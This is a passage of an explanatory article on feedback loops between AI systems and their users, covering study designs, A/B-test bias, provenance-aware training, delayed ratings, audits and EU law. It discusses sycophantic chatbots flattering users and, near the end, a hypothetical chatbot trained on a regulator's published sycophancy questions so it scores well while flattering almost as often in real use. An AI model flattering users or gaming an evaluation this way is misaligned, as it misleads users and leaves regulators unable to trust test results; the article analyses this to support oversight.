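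The ratings are even less informative about gradual disempowerment. The experts did not rate loss of human agency, the closest match among the 24 risks, as one of the five most severe. But they considered only the period up to 2030, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could take much longer.

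## How can a loop be detected and interrupted?

To find out whether a slow loop is already running, researchers have to compare people and models that have been through it with similar ones that haven't, because expert ratings can't show this. Unexposed groups are disappearing, however. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults said they use AI every day. People who don't use it daily still read AI-written web pages and apply to companies that screen applications with AI.

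Random assignment doesn't always solve this. *Tailored to you* reports a chatbot trial in which participants in every group came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, and felt closer to it. Because all the groups changed in this way, comparing them can't show whether the chatbot caused the change or people grew more comfortable with the study. Outside a trial, people also choose their own tools, so heavy and light users may have differed from the start.

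Companies can also change a system in the middle of a study. During the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which used the normal algorithmic feed. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

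The academics on that project had better access than most. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject their study designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that private companies own most of the records of long-term chatbot use. Some users donate their chats to researchers, but those users may not be typical.

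### What four kinds of study can show

| Design | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term randomised trial | Whether one version of a system changes users more than another version, or than no system | Effects on people outside the trial, and effects slower than the trial |
| Group kept on an older or unranked version | The combined effect of the updates or ranking that the group did not get | Effects of earlier exposure, and effects that reach the group through other people |
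| Browser extension that alters outputs | Whether particular outputs affect users, without the company's help | Phone apps, and how other people and the company's next model respond |
| Natural experiment around a model release | Whether the behaviour of a large population changes abruptly with the model | Slow changes, and other causes that arrive on the same date |

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, but they typically last only weeks. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, repeated use of a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. In longer trials, participants drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed Stray and colleagues' browser extension, 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups,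 but having fewer answers makes small effects harder to detect.

A company can keep a group of users on an older version for years at little cost. However, Gauthier and colleagues found that people who leave X's algorithmic feed keep following the accounts it led them to, so they still differ from people who never used it. Assigning new users to the group before they have any history would avoid this problem, but they would still read posts that other people had tailored to the algorithm.

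Browser extensions let researchers work independently of platforms. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes an extension that intercepts posts and edits or reorders them before the page displays them. Researchers could edit a chatbot's replies in the same way, for instance to remove flattery. But one user's extension doesn't influence what other people write. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation more if platforms adopted them, partly because people would then have a reason to adapt what they post, but their experiment could not test this.

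Model releases affect everyone at once, so they are attractive for studying whole populations. However, a change in users' messages after an update could come from the new model's abilities or refusals, a problem Qiu and colleagues had with their WildChat data. A staggered release would help. If a company gave a new model to some countries a month before others, in random order, researchers could use the countries still waiting to measure the effect of the news and the season. This would still show only how the new model affected people, not whether earlier users' behaviour had shaped the model.

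### Why ordinary A/B tests can hide a loop

Technology companies constantly run randomised trials known as A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. The versions often learn from the same pool of data, which makes these tests less suited to studying loops than they seem.

Suppose version A of a video site promotes angry videos and version B does not. If A's users click on the angry videos and both versions train on those clicks, B starts to promote them too. The gap between the versions narrows, and the company concludes that A's ranking made little difference. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this "symbiosis bias". In their simulations, the bias sometimes made users appear to take up an algorithm's recommendations at nearly ten times the true rate.

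A real test that promoted recently published content in some countries also showed signs that data had leaked between the treated and untreated groups. Engagement with recent content rose more in untreated countries whose users shared more tastes with users in the treated ones. This is a correlation, though, and the countries may have differed in other ways.

One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data, but each version then has less data to learn from, which may hurt one version's performance more than the other's. Another is to assign each cluster of similar users, such as a country, to one version, so that less information crosses between the groups. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared pool of data but weighting each record by how likely it would have been to appear in each version's own data. The company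 has to estimate those probabilities, which can be hard.

### A study that could test a complete loop

With separate training data, researchers could also test a whole loop. Suppose 20 large companies each get their own copy of a chatbot. In ten of them, chosen at random, the copy is slightly too agreeable and sides with the user in 60% of evenly balanced workplace disputes, compared with 50% in the other ten.

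After three months, employees at all 20 companies rate the same set of answers. The researchers use each company's ratings to train a new copy for that company, always starting from the same neutral model. The new copies go back to the companies, and the cycle repeats for two years.

The outcome is how often each new copy sides with the user in a fixed set of disputes that the employees never see. The comparison group is the ten companies that began with the neutral chatbot. An existing taste for flattery or growing familiarity with chatbots would affect both groups equally. Because the new copies start from the same model and learn from ratings of the same answers, any consistent gap between the groups must come from the first chatbots' effect on their users.

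If the gap starts at 10 points and is 4 points after the first retraining, the loop's gain is 0.4. A gap close to zero after retraining would be evidence against the loop closing. A gain reliably below 1 would show that the loop closes but does not amplify the error. With 20 separate loops, the researchers could also tell a real effect from chance differences between training runs.

Employees would still use other chatbots at home, which would make differences between the two groups harder to detect. A null result would not rule out effects that take ten years to appear. The researchers would also need consent and a rule for stopping early, since they would be giving half the companies a chatbot they suspect is harmful.

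### Tracking where evidence comes from

An organisation can weaken one link in a loop without first proving that the loop is complete. For example, weighting patrol data and retaining human-written text limit how much a system's output distorts its later training data. Provenance records, which show where information came from, could do something similar for beliefs by helping a model detect when an opinion first came from its own output.

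In a study published in October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested whether models can learn to use such records. They wrote artificial cases with yes-or-no answers, on subjects such as the position of a valve. Each case gave the track records of several sources, then reports, each labelled as a new measurement or a repeat of an earlier one. This was enough to calculate the correct probability exactly.

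Ordinary training teaches a model the right probability for each case separately. The new method also compares different versions of the same case. It penalises the model for changing its answer when someone only repeats old evidence, and for changing it by the wrong amount when new evidence arrives after many repetitions.

The researchers trained two small models, each with about 4 billion parameters. In one test, they added eight successive reports that quoted the model's latest answer back to it. With ordinary training, the models' answers drifted by an average of 1.0 to 1.1 units of log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 50% into about 74%. The new method cut the drift by 89% to 91%, which would turn 50% into 52% or 53%.

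The error in the models' response to new evidence also fell, by 41% in one model and 44% in the other, so they did not pass this test simply by ignoring all new reports. When a copy and a new measurement differed only in their labels, the difference in the models' responses was only 3% to 7% of the correct size after ordinary training, but 77% to 78% after the new training.

Huang and colleagues then simulated a loop in which a more confident model led more people to repeat its claims. The new method reduced errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. However, the simulated people followed a fixed formula, and the models received complete and correct labels. The new method also used 13 versions of each case in training, compared with seven for ordinary training, so the extra examples could explain some of the improvement.

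Real provenance records would have gaps, but they might not need to be perfect. In the earlier example of 100 users estimating a train delay, the loop had a gain of 1.21. A chatbot that recognised and discounted 18% of the confidence returning to it would bring the gain below 1. But a chatbot that mistook two independent witnesses for copies would discard real evidence.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act makes some records of origin compulsory by requiring providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December to comply. The marks could help developers filter training data, but they don't record where the claims in a text came from, and they are absent when a person repeats a chatbot's opinion in their own words.

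### Rewarding later judgement

Users usually give a thumbs-up before they have acted on the advice. Mitchell and colleagues propose training models on measures of longer-term outcomes, such as signs that users are losing skills, but they report no results. A simpler approach would be to ask users to rate important advice again two weeks later.

Suppose 80% of users like a reply that encourages them to send an angry message, while 60% like one that suggests waiting a day. Two weeks later, 40% approve of the first reply and 65% of the second. Training on the later ratings instead of the immediate ones would change the favoured reply from the first to the second.

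Later ratings would be better at detecting regret than at detecting false beliefs, since someone who still holds a false belief after two weeks will probably still approve of the reply that encouraged it. To detect false beliefs, developers could ask for ratings after users have seen the evidence on both sides, or have an independent expert check the claim.

A system trained over a longer horizon can also score better by influencing the later judgement, so developers might need a penalty for shifting preferences like the one Carroll and colleagues tested. Another, practical problem is that people who answer a survey two weeks later may differ from those who don't.

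### Helping people notice their habits

People can't easily correct a habit they haven't noticed. Mitchell and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues on how users may overestimate a model's benefits while misjudging how much they depend on it. A monthly summary might show a programmer that she had accepted 95% of the AI's suggestions unchanged, or show someone that he had asked about the same family argument eleven times.

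Li and colleagues recommend clear ways for users to review an assistant's memory and challenge what it has inferred about them, but do not test whether this changes behaviour. A summary of how often a user accepts the system's suggestions could easily fail to help, since accepting 95% of them may be sensible if they are good. A fair test would show the summary to a random half of users and measure whether they catch more of the system's mistakes than the other half.

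Li and colleagues also warn against making an assistant argumentative whenever a conversation becomes repetitive, citing evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. A tool that looks for unhealthy patterns needs a long record of private conversations, so they recommend collecting as little data as possible and keeping it for a limited time to prevent the safeguard from becoming surveillance.

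### Audits and practice without AI

Organisations can measure how well staff check an AI system by planting known errors. In the earlier example of the benefits office, staff recorded only 15 of the system's 50 errors a month. Suppose a manager adds 20 deliberate errors to randomly chosen claims and staff catch six. A catch rate of 30% implies that the 15 recorded errors come from a total of about 50. The estimate would be rough after a single month, and it works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The manager would also have to remove any planted errors that staff missed, before they affected a claimant.

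Setting aside some cases for people to handle without AI gives staff practice and shows whether their skills are declining. The US aviation regulator has similarly encouraged airlines since 2013 to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much unassisted practice doctors need, because the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they kept working without AI on some days. Random selection of the cases would matter because unassisted results would look too good if staff turned the system off only for easy cases.

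An audit of cumulative effects would go beyond such spot checks by following the same users over time. Li and colleagues suggest that companies report which version they tested, on whom and for how long. They accept that this is expensive, and would ask for less evidence for a tool with one narrow task than for a chatbot that gives personal advice for years.

These measures would complement caps on reliance, memory resets and the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

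### What EU law asks

Article 15(4) of the AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. They must also take suitable measures to mitigate any such loops.

This would fit a credit-scoring system that keeps learning from the repayments of people it approved. It fits a general chatbot less well, because most chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act and their parameters usually change only when the developer releases an update. The article also does not set a maximum gain or prescribe a test.

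The duty does not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 has the same dates, which were postponed by an amending regulation that the law firm Cooley reports came into force on 27 July 2026. National authorities can then fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, public health and mental well-being. The rules cover services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. The companies have to consider how their recommender systems contribute, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and pay for an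 annual independent audit. The first designated services have had these duties since August 2023. A chatbot is covered only if it is part of a designated service or the Commission designates it separately.

The Commission can fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data, but not for a poor risk assessment. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the harm from addictive features, including its personalised recommendations. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that the largest platforms don't publish. They could use this data to follow recommendations and users' responses over several rounds, which outsiders have rarely been able to do.

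Kolt and colleagues argue for acting before all the evidence is in. They compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before the disease has spread. But early rules are more likely to target the wrong link, so Kolt and colleagues also want regulators to keep revising the rules as evidence arrives.

### How rules can set off new loops

Companies also adapt to a regulator's tests. Suppose a regulator publishes 500 questions to measure sycophancy, and a developer trains its chatbot on them. Flattery falls from 20% to 4% of answers on the test but only from 20% to 18% in ordinary conversations. The regulator sees an 80% improvement and may decide that stricter rules are unnecessary, even though the chatbot flatters users almost as often as before.

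Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that such responses are normal. Companies may redesign or relabel a product to avoid a high-risk category, or pass the risk on to their customers. Harm then appears to fall where the regulator is looking and grows elsewhere. He adds that the companies with the most resources for compliance may also be the best at managing appearances. Paz offers no data on how often this happens, and he doesn't show that the rules do more harm than good. A company that has to train its model not to flatter users on a test may well reduce some flattery in general use too.

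Companies can mention a risk more often in their formal reports without saying much about it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies, which must by law describe their main risks. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed it in substantive detail. Across all years, only seven reports disclosed a specific harm that AI had caused. The study does not show that the disclosure rules caused the vagueness, since many companies may have known little about their risks or had no harm to report.

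Regulators can make a test harder to game by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. In the sycophancy example, a second set of 500 unpublished questions would have revealed the gap between 4% and 18%. A test that measured effects on users would be even harder to game, but companies might then avoid serving the people most likely to do badly, such as those who are already lonely or ill.
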